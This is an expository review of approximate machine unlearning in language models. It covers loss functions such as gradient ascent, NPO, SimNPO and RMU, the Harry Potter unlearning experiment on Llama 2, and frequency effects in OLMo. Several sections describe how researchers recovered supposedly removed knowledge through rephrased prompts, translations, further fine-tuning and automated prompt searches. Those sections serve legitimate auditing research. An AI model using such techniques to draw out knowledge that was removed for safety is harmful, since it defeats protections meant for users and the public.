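# Limits of approximate machine unlearning when removing foundational knowledge

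## What approximate unlearning is and what makes knowledge foundational

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model lose something it has learned, such as one person's records, the text of a novel, or a body of knowledge about dangerous pathogens. The most direct method is to remove the unwanted material from the training data and retrain the model from the beginning. For a large language model (a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word), this costs far too much to repeat for every request, so most researchers look for cheaper changes to the finished model that have nearly the same effect. How well those changes work depends heavily on what the model should lose. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages, and that many other facts imply, is harder to remove than an obscure phone number.

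Privacy was the first reason to want machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data. Liu notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024) that companies could easily comply when the data was structured, as when Google removed links from its search index, but that the right was not proposed with machine learning in mind. It is still unclear whether Article 17 covers trained models. Researchers often assume that it does, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), though requiring a company to erase a whole model because one person asked would be an extreme reading.

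Copyright raises a similar demand, and both have reached the courts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, a decision later overturned in court, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. The third motive is safety. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can find prompts that get past the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the hazardous knowledge would be safer even then, because it would have none to reveal.

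These motives require different standards of proof. Someone who withdraws their data may be entitled to evidence that it is gone, whereas a developer who wants a safer model can accept a measured improvement.

During training, each passage of text slightly shifts a great many of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and the next passage shifts many of the same weights again. As a result, no one can identify weights that hold a particular phone number and nothing else, whereas in a database the number sits in a row that can be deleted without affecting the others. Taking an item out of the training data also doesn't guarantee that it stays out of the output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can still produce pictures of Mickey Mouse even though its training data include him only in people's personal photographs.

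### Exact and approximate unlearning

The training data D is divided into a forget set F, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set R, which represents what it should keep. The hardest part of R to protect is usually adjacent knowledge, which is close in subject to the forget set, such as medicine when the target is biology. Collateral damage is any loss of knowledge or ability that unlearning should have left intact.

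Training on R gives a distribution of possible models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Exact unlearning means producing a model from that same distribution, which retraining on R does by construction. SISA, a scheme Liu describes, splits the data into N separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose part held the unwanted data, which takes about 1/N of the compute. The drawback is that large language models owe much of their ability to training one big model on all the data together.

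Approximate unlearning is any cheaper change to a trained model that aims to come close to the exact result. The most common formal version borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can depend on one person's data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it as follows. Let U be the unlearned model and T a model trained from scratch on R. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

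Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(T ∈ S) + δ

and

Pr(T ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ S) + δ.

The unlearned model has any given property with almost the same probability as a retrained model. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. For example, if ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and half of all retrained models would have some property, then the unlearned model has it with a probability between about 45% and 55%. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

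Few methods for language models come with a guarantee of this kind. Many of the proofs cover only convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. In practice, "approximate unlearning" usually means adjusting the model and testing whether it behaves roughly as it should. The usual ideal is retrain equivalence, in which the unlearned model predicts as a model trained only on the retain set would. Much work also relies on local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set (a gradient gives the direction in which to move each weight to raise or lower an error). Local unlearning cannot in general reach retrain equivalence, because two models trained on the same data in a different order can respond differently to the same correction.

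### How the main methods work

Nearly all of the methods below minimize a sum of two terms:

L = E_F(ℓ_forget) + α · E_R(ℓ_retain)

Here E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_forget is low when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers. The retain loss ℓ_retain is low when the model still does well on the rest, and α sets the weight of this loss. p(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y after prompt x, and p₀(y|x) is the original model's probability. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x). For a large model, the "retain set" in this formula is usually a sample of R or a stand-in such as general encyclopedia text, rather than all of R, so the objective does not directly protect knowledge missing from that data.

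**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set. Its loss is

ℓ_forget = log p(y|x),

which falls as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. The trouble is that it has no floor. An answer with a probability already near zero still pushes the weights about as hard as before, so the model keeps moving away from where it started. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: general ability drops quickly to zero and the output turns to gibberish. Stopping early can avoid this, but they found no reliable pattern in when to stop.

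**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is their remedy. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected ones:

ℓ_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), which shrinks as the answer's probability p falls below its original value p₀. With β = 1, the weight is about 0.18 when the answer is at a tenth of its original probability and about 0.02 at a hundredth. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

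**SimNPO** drops the comparison with the original model. In its default form the loss is

ℓ_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + p(y|x)^(β/|y|)),

where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens (an optional margin γ makes the demand stricter). The reason for the change matters for deeply learned facts. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that NPO spends its effort in the wrong places. An answer that the original model had memorized strongly starts with a high p₀, and NPO then tends to give it a smaller weight, though it needs the most work. At the very start, p equals p₀ for every example, so every weight is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent just when the damage is easiest to do.

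**Refusal training** replaces the unwanted answer with a fixed one:

ℓ_forget = −log p("I don't know" | x)

Teaching a model to answer "I don't know" uses ordinary training on a new response, so it does not risk the collapse that gradient ascent causes. However, the model typically learns to refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way also answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

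**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works on the inside of the network instead of its answers. Let h(x) be the activations, the list of numbers that the network computes for text x at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) the same list in the original model. The two losses, as given by Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, are

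ℓ_forget = ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

ℓ_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where u is a random direction, fixed in advance, and c sets how far to push. On hazardous text the activations move toward a meaningless point, and on other text they stay where they were. Dang and colleagues showed that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so that it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. The method can also misfire. Experiments in *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set, in an otherwise harmless question, was enough to disrupt the reply.

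Fan and colleagues compared several of these methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, with 5% of the data as the forget set. They used a p-value to measure whether the unlearned model could be told apart from a retrained one, where 1 is a perfect match and anything under 0.05 counts as failure. SimNPO scored 0.99 and NPO 0.79, while gradient ascent and refusal training both scored about two in a billion. However, the invented authors are close to the easiest possible target, because the model learned about them in a brief round of extra training and nothing else in its training data mentions them.

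### Removal, suppression and the word "unlearning"

Information has been removed from a model when no one can recover it from the weights. It has only been suppressed if the model no longer gives it in its answers but the weights still hold it.

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, along with questions about some of the people. It then used refusal training to make the models answer "I don't know" to questions about certain people. When given the opening of a biography of one of those people, up to the point where the fact should appear, the models still completed the sentence with at least 98% accuracy. They had learned a new reply to the question, but the fact was still in the weights.

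A change of wording was enough to expose the fact here. In harder cases, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and measure whether the lost knowledge returns faster or further than it should. Any model can learn a fact it is taught, so the signs of suppression are that knowledge returns too quickly or that facts return that were not in the extra training. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which small amounts of further training, or merely storing the weights at lower precision, brought back supposedly forgotten material. Stricter proof may not be possible. Liu explains that two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so an auditor who sees only the weights may be unable to confirm even exact unlearning.

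Because suppressing knowledge differs from removing it, researchers disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for deletion that starts from a precisely specified forget set and uses the retrained model as its standard. Much of what is now called unlearning starts instead from a policy about what the model should not do. "Forget Stephen King," for example, could refer to biographical facts, the novels, or any discussion of the films, and no training set determines which. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training on "I don't know" as refusal. Bogen and colleagues similarly think that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are closer to the ordinary work of shaping a model's behavior.

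A score of zero on the forget set is ideal if the aim is to stop the model from producing the information, but it can be badly wrong if the aim is to match a model retrained without the data. MUSE, another benchmark, includes a task of unlearning news articles. In Fan and colleagues' results, a model retrained without those articles still scored 20.75 for reproducing their text and 33.32 on questions about them, presumably because news prose is predictable and other articles cover the same events. Gradient ascent drove both scores to 0, which fully meets the first aim but greatly overshoots the second. It also reduced the model's score on the retained news to 0.

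There are fair objections to the strict usage. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a frontier model just to obtain a reference, and for many purposes users and regulators need only that the model not reveal the information. Yoon and colleagues accept that these other goals have value, but reply that the difficulty and expense of reaching a goal do not change what the goal is. They say researchers who lack a retrained model should name the substitute they used or claim only non-disclosure. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors qualified it by specifying the guarantee and the test. This use as an umbrella term seems more likely to prevail, since the broad usage is well established. Xu and colleagues, who surveyed research up to August 2026, keep the broad word but distinguish behavioral suppression, the editing of single facts and attempts at removal from the weights,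 and they require different evidence for each.

### Three senses of foundational knowledge

Krishnan and colleagues open with two requests that most unlearning methods treat alike: to forget that Montreal is a city in Canada, and to forget the phone number of the paper's first author. Only the first fact is foundational. Liu describes the same contrast as a spectrum of hardness, from car accidents in Palo Alto, to who the US president is, to the fact that the sun rises every day. But "foundational" covers three different properties, and each can cause problems on its own.

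Frequency is one thing that makes knowledge foundational. Montreal and Canada occur together in an enormous number of documents, such as news reports, hockey results, addresses and travel guides, while a private phone number may occur only once. Each repetition words the fact that Montreal is in Canada differently and trains the model further toward the same answer. A forget set of twenty questions about Montreal covers a tiny share of those wordings.

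A model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from facts it retains. Even if every sentence that places Montreal in Canada were removed from the training data, a model that had learned that Montreal is in Quebec, and that Quebec is a Canadian province, could infer that Montreal is in Canada. Preventing this would require removing one of those two facts, which nobody asked to delete, or damaging the model's ability to combine facts. It also becomes unclear what the deletion request covers. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. These problems hardly arise for a phone number, because no other facts imply its digits, and a model could at most guess them from the general pattern of phone numbers.

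The last property is entanglement, the degree to which two areas of knowledge share structure inside a network. A model that completes "Montreal is in" with "Canada" probably uses much of the same machinery to complete "Toronto is in", or to answer any question about where a city is. A change to the weights that makes "Canada" less likely in the first case can easily do so in the others. Removing knowledge of hazardous biology could similarly damage knowledge of ordinary medicine, on a larger scale. Researchers can assess frequency by counting documents and implication by logic, but they have to measure entanglement in the network itself because it depends on how that particular network organized what it learned.

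The three often occur together, as they do for Montreal, but not always. An advertising slogan can appear very often in the training data even though no other fact implies it. The training data may never state which country a small village is in, yet the answer can still follow from the name of its county. A rare laboratory technique can depend on the same internal structure as a whole field of harmless chemistry.

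Frequency and implication also undermine retrain equivalence, the standard by which researchers would like to judge success. If the forget set is one travel guide to Montreal, a model retrained without it would still place the city in Canada, because thousands of other texts do. Matching that model requires almost no change to the original. Liu remarks that when data fit perfectly with the rest, an ideal unlearning algorithm should change nothing. Deleting the one document that contains the phone number is nearly the same as making the model unable to give it, but deleting the travel guide would not make the model unable to place Montreal in Canada. To achieve that by retraining, researchers would have to find and remove every text that states or implies the fact, and a model trained on what remained would know much less about Canada.

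## Harry Potter in Llama 2

Knowledge of the Harry Potter world looks easier to remove than the location of Montreal, because that world is fictional, comes from seven books, and has many names that occur nowhere else. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), both at Microsoft, tried to remove it from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had recently released. In a blog post, they noted that the bland opening "When Harry went back to school that fall" was enough to make the original model write a detailed story set in J. K. Rowling's world. They believed theirs was the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models, and they published the altered model so that others could look for remnants of the removed knowledge.

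### The method, step by step

Gradient ascent gave Eldan and Russinovich poor results, and two of their example sentences suggest why. In "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry". Penalizing the model for predicting it would mostly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" for long enough only makes "Hermione" the most likely word. Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to predict the word that a model without the books would have predicted, which they called the generic prediction. They had no such model, so they had to estimate this prediction.

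*Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs* first trains a copy of Llama 2 further on the forget set, which holds 2.1 million tokens of the novels and 1 million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them. This "reinforced" copy brings up the books with little prompting. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing before it mentions Harry. After "Harry Potter studies", it should give "magic" a higher score than the original model does, and this increase identifies "magic" as a word that comes from the books.

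Next, they had GPT-4 go through passages and list expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. They made these substitutions in the text and ran the original Llama 2 on the result. Nothing in "Jon studies" favors "magic" as the next word, so "law" or "art" becomes a natural continuation.

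The third step combines the two sources. For each possible next token, let t be the original model's score on the renamed text and r the reinforced copy's score on the text as Rowling wrote it. The generic score is

g = t − α · max(0, r − t),

with α set to 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "magic" scores 4 after "Jon studies" and 9 from the reinforced copy after "Harry Potter studies". Its generic score is 4 − 5 × 5 = −21. If "law" scores 5 and 3, the copy has not raised it, so it stays at 5 and wins.

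Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text, using the selected generic tokens as targets. The model learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as if the text were "Jon studies". In the published run, the probability of "magic" after this prompt fell from 22% to 8% after 80 training steps and to zero after 120. The probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

Eldan and Russinovich deliberately left the original names in the input because they wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. If the method had only made the model treat "Harry" as "Jon", the whole story would have survived under another name, and a user could have swapped the names back. Renaming also meant that a passage in which Harry introduces himself would teach the model that a character called Harry gives his name as Jon. They therefore left repeated names out of the training loss and lowered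 the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

Both the reinforced copy and the renaming mattered. The reinforced copy alone failed on prompts as basic as the one about Harry's best friends. Renaming alone could reduce familiarity just as far, but it lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0.61, compared with 0.66 for the full method.

### The scores in 2023

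In their summary, Eldan and Russinovich say the fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. Elsewhere they say it took about 30 minutes on four GPUs, which would be two GPU-hours. Training Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours.

"Who's Harry Potter?" measured "familiarity" in two ways. In the first, the model completed 300 prompts based on passages from the books, and GPT-4 graded how much each completion revealed. A detail unique to Harry Potter counted five times as much as one that was only typical of the books, such as a wizard the prompt hadn't mentioned. The second was the average probability the model gave to book-specific next words on 30 prompts. The other rows below show scores on standard tests of reading, commonsense and school science.

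| Measure | Original | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, next-word probability | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 |

The model's familiarity with Harry Potter fell by about 98% on both measures, mostly in the first 20 steps. Scores on all seven benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. These losses are small, but none of the benchmarks covers adjacent knowledge, such as other fantasy novels or British folklore.

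The model still leaked a few details from the books. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts but credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series. It also retained the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich judged that the leaks revealed nothing beyond what is on Wikipedia. They also warned that tests based on prompts and completions could miss knowledge that more adversarial testing would find.

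### What other researchers recovered

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) published an early audit in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They split the first four books into about 1,000 passages and found 188 to which the original and unlearned models gave nearly the same likelihood score, a sign that the unlearning had missed them. When they gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each, it continued 10 of them in a way that GPT-4 rated as close to the real story. Ten is a small number, and 200 words of context provide many clues, so the model's answers to direct questions are more informative. It correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, a name it is unlikely to have guessed. It also explained correctly that "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but placed the spell in a "Magic for Good" series by another author, which suggests that it had kept the fact but lost the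 link to the title.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examine the unlearned model most fully in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. In their run of the familiarity test, it scored 77% below the original, a large drop but smaller than the one first reported. It also scored below the original when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, although the original did badly in those languages too. Unlearning worked better than the trivial alternative of telling the ordinary Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. Prompts written to get around the training raised familiarity modestly, as did a short plot summary.

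Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity measure favored the unlearning method. To score high on familiarity, a model has to write Harry Potter terms, which the fine-tuning discouraged. So they built a trivia set of 1,239 questions. When the unlearned model only had to choose between answers A and B, most of the gap between it and the original disappeared. On short written answers, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to pick out the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original for the easier questions, and the gap was small for the harder ones. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) also reports that the unlearned model is fluent and can still answer multiple-choice questions about the books.

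Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, about a tenth of the series, and its familiarity returned to nearly the original Llama 2's level. This is weaker evidence than the trivia results because it is hard to separate recovery from new learning. They gave the same extra training to the original model, but not to a model that had never seen the books.

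To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, applied the method themselves to four models, including larger and newer ones. They measured the share of about 250 prompts on which a model produced at least one reference unique to the books. They then used an automated search to find text that steered the model back toward the subject when added to the prompt, and measured the share again.

| Model | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned, with added text |
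|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.67% | 0% | 8.37% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.72% | 15.54% | 53.39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.58% | 22.71% | 67.33% |

Before any search, the method suppressed the references completely in Llama 2 7B, the model on which Eldan and Russinovich had developed it, but only partly in the 13B and 8B models. OPT, in the last column, gave no references even before unlearning, yet the search drew some out of it, so some of what such a search finds may be due to chance rather than retained knowledge. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this problem with a more powerful technique, which can make a model produce any text, including text that was never in its training data. To and Le's search is more constrained, and chance would hardly explain a jump from 16% to 53%.

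### Why the books are too small a forget set

No one outside Meta knew exactly what Llama 2 was trained on, so Eldan and Russinovich relied on reports that the data included Books3, a collection of pirated books that contains the series. But a model can also learn who Snape is from film reviews, fan fiction, quizzes, encyclopedias and newspapers, in many languages. Their forget set contained the novels and text imitating some of the discussion about them. They suspected that some knowledge survived because the set left out topics such as the theme park and the merchandise.

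An informal test by Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, fits that suspicion. Ten plain prompts produced two explicit mentions of Harry Potter, one of them in a correct definition of "muggle" that credited the books to Terry Pratchett. The clearest leak came from a later question about a news story in which a British man complained that being called Harry Potter had made his life ridiculous. The model replied that the man shared his name with one of the most famous fictional characters in the world and correctly named Rowling as the author. The forget set contained novels, blog posts and wiki entries, but apparently no news. It may have a similar gap in languages other than English. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that simple questions in Russian easily drew out facts about Dumbledore and Snape, a less favorable result for unlearning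 than Lynch and colleagues got with translated prompts.

Even retraining Llama 2 without the books would leave much of its knowledge of Harry Potter in place. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, on the text of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could reproduce four short passages word for word. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that very likely appeared elsewhere in its training data. A Llama 2 retrained without Rowling's novels would likewise still describe Harry Potter as a wizard who goes to Hogwarts.

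Eldan and Russinovich aimed for retrain equivalence, but they used a conflicting test, which was whether the model knew anything about the Harry Potter universe. Under retrain equivalence, listing Hogwarts among fictional schools is correct behavior, and the unlearned model's claim that Harry Potter is "a British actor, writer, and director" is an error. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports worse errors, such as the claim that the series was written not by Rowling but by Michael Morpurgo, a real children's author. Eldan and Russinovich attributed such errors to Llama 2's general tendency to make up answers when it lacks knowledge. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because a model retrained without the novels would still know who wrote them.

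Eldan and Russinovich foresaw that their method might remove too much, including what the model had learned from Wikipedia, and proposed fine-tuning the model afterwards on whatever it should have kept. Later results make this look risky. If a plot summary in the prompt is enough to raise the model's familiarity with the series, training on encyclopedia articles about it could restore more knowledge than those articles contain.

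Widening the forget set can also damage other knowledge, because texts that mention Harry Potter cover other subjects too. Lynch and colleagues found that familiarity had already dropped in four of five related subjects, with significant losses in English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The films may be part of the target, as in the request to forget Stephen King. Forget sets are also hard to choose outside fiction. Xu and colleagues point out that the facts someone wants removed may come from unidentified training records, so a forget set chosen for convenience can miss some of them.

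Eldan and Russinovich also acknowledged that their example suited their method. The books are full of distinctive names, which make their content easy to identify, and GPT-4 already had knowledge of the series when it compiled the dictionary, though early experiments suggested that a model without that knowledge could also pick out the names. Renaming works for real people too. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) builds on the idea by replacing the name of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach with that of an unknown person, so that the model's prediction no longer depends on the facts of Wattenbach's life. However, Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their technique would work unchanged on textbooks, which have fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. A biology textbook explains infection in words that doctors also use, so a list of substitute names could not separate the textbook's explanation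 from a doctor's.

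## Capital cities and famous books in OLMo

Nobody outside Meta could count how often Hogwarts appeared in Llama 2's training data, so the Harry Potter experiments can't show whether repetition made the books hard to remove. Krishnan and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly, first by training small models on facts about invented people, which let them choose how often each fact appeared. They then worked on OLMo-7B, the Allen Institute for AI's 7-billion-parameter model, whose training text anyone can search. They expected gradient-based unlearning to work less well on facts that had appeared more often.

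### Invented people, repeated ten times

Each of the 10,000 invented biographies has six sentences, which give a person's birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. ChatGPT wrote 50 sentence templates for each detail, so each biography could be worded in a vast number of ways. Half of the people formed the retain set. Two groups, each about a sixth of the total, served as forget sets. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the other's, with the wording varied. The remaining sixth served to measure side effects.

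The models were versions of GPT-2 with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. They trained on everyone's biography, but on questions and answers about the retain set only. To name the employer of anyone else, a model had to apply its question-answering skill to a person who had appeared only in biographies. By the end of training the models scored about 80% on such questions for every group, so the frequent and rare groups started nearly level. (The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.)

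In the 20-million-parameter model, Krishnan and colleagues ran gradient ascent only on questions about employers, and accuracy fell well below 20% for both the frequent and rare groups. When the model had to complete biographies instead, accuracy remained about 20 points higher for the frequent group.

The two measures diverge because they test the fact in different ways. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of an employer's name after a question, which it can do partly by damaging the step from question to answer, without breaking the link between the person and the employer. The group held out to measure side effects supports this reading. Unlearning did not target this group's facts, yet its question accuracy dropped by 25% and its biography completion by only 10%. Some of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of skill at answering questions. Any damage to the biographies was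 a side effect, and the link that training had reinforced ten times as often withstood it better. SimNPO produced the same gap, but refusal training, which barely affected the biographies, did not.

A theorem in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) suggests why repetition would have this effect. It concerns a simplified one-layer version of the network that language models use, trained for a single pass with learning rate ε. If a subject and relation appear together n times, the strength S with which the network stores the fact satisfies

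S ≥ n · c · ε,

where c is a positive constant, provided the subject doesn't appear too much more often in other contexts. Ten times the repetition raises this guaranteed minimum tenfold. The theorem doesn't cover unlearning, but a fact stored more strongly plausibly takes a larger change to undo.

The biographies are the clearest evidence that frequency has an effect, because the researchers drew the details at random and no other facts support the details of people who appear often more than those of people who appear rarely. But repetition and variety of wording increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

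### Larger models

The gap between the frequent and rare groups persisted at all four model sizes. In larger models, gradient ascent reduced question accuracy further but left more of the biographies intact. Krishnan and colleagues concluded that complete erasure becomes harder with scale. However, the two larger models also used a learning rate of 0.00008 and a retain weight of 25, against 0.0002 and 20 for the two smaller ones. The smaller training steps and stronger pull toward the original answers could have protected the biographies regardless of model size.

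Results on larger models depend on the method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tried two methods on models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, with facts about Harry Potter and US senators. Eldan and Russinovich's method reduced the largest model's recall of facts about the senators only slightly, from 55.5% to 50.6%, while gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs reduced it to 29.4%. The largest model was Llama 2 13B.

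### Capitals, authors and Wikipedia questions

For OLMo, Krishnan and colleagues collected questions about capitals, book authors, and a mixture of relations from Wikipedia, such as which continent a country is in. They counted how often the two names in each fact occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, and used the counts to split each set into rare, middle, and frequent groups. They unlearned the rare or the frequent group and used the middle one as the retain set.

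| Questions | Median count, rare | Median count, middle | Median count, frequent | Frequent ÷ rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Wikipedia relations | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |

The rare capitals are rare relative to other capitals. China and Beijing occur together 28 million times, while Aruba and Oranjestad, the most common pair among the rare capitals, occur together 44,341 times, still about twice the figure for the median book in the frequent group.

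The researchers tested forgetting with reworded questions and with a true-or-false test, which showed OLMo a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For a similar loss of general ability, OLMo forgot the rare facts more than the frequent ones. In some runs its generated answers about frequent facts deteriorated, but it could still recognize the correct answers, scoring 99% or above on the true-or-false test.

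Krishnan and colleagues describe the advantage of rare facts as consistent, but in the book experiments they note it only in generated answers under gradient ascent and in true-or-false scores under refusal training. They note it in neither measure under SimNPO. Books had the smallest difference in frequency, so their hypothesis would predict a weaker effect there.

The true-or-false test scores only correct pairs, so a model inclined to reply "True" would do well without knowing anything about capitals. Such a bias can't explain the whole result, because the same test did detect losses for rare facts, but it makes the 99% figure weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears.

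Generated answers and probabilities also gave different results for side effects. The nearby tests used the kinds of tasks in OLMo's final round of training, and the distant ones covered world facts, school subjects and commonsense. Generated answers got worse on both, especially when the prompt included no worked examples. Scores that depend only on probabilities, such as those on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, did not fall, even in runs where question answering had deteriorated considerably. A developer who measured forgetting by generated answers and side effects by multiple-choice benchmarks would therefore overestimate the forgetting and underestimate the side effects. The nearby tests were chosen by type of task, and none of the tests checked related knowledge, such as whether a model that had forgotten Paris as the capital could still place the Louvre.

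Usable settings for OLMo were hard to find. During tuning, the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively, even though the researchers had added ordinary training on the question text to stabilize it. They used the same working settings for both groups, so separate tuning doesn't explain the advantage of rare facts.

### Frequency or connections?

Co-occurrence counts are a rough measure of how often text states a fact. One of the "rare" facts is that William Shakespeare wrote *Othello*. Its count is 128 because the question used the full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which few people write out. "Brewing" and "beer" occur together more than seven million times, but probably mostly in text that doesn't state that brewing produces beer.

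A more serious difficulty is that frequent facts also tend to have more connections. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measures an entity's popularity by how many other facts refer to it, and reports that this number tracks how often the entity appears on Wikipedia. France and Paris occur together 18 million times in Dolma, and facts about French ministries, museums and railway lines also point to Paris as the capital. The OLMo experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of these connections. *GONE* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It reports that commonsense relations were much harder to remove from Llama 3 8B than specific facts from Wikidata, a public database, but commonsense is both repeated very often and implied by many other facts.

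The model may also use some of the same internal mechanisms to recall different capitals. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared the weight changes needed to unlearn different facts, and estimated that removing "The capital of France is Paris" also removes "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Frequency counts don't capture this overlap. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) found that the best predictors of collateral damage were features describing how the forget set relates to the knowledge being tested. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) instead uses the internal pathways through which the model processes an item to predict how hard it will be to unlearn.

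Rare facts may also be easier to suppress without being easier to remove. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from those it can also recall. In 10 of 13 models, the gap between rare and popular facts was much larger in recall than in storage. A small change to a model might therefore stop it from producing a fact it could barely recall. The losses on OLMo's true-or-false test are some evidence against this explanation, since that test requires only recognition.

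### Tests on other models

The closest replication so far supports Krishnan and colleagues in one condition and contradicts them in another. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) took the most and least popular 5% of a large set of facts about cities, 482 of each, and unlearned them from Llama 3.1 8B. They used both the released model and a copy they had first fine-tuned on questions and answers that included these facts. "Gradient difference" in the table is gradient ascent with a retain loss. The scores are another language model's ratings of the answers' accuracy, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

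| Model and facts | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released, rare | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.349 |
| As released, popular | 0.915 | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.773 | 0.507 | 0.572 | 0.521 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.862 | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.276 |

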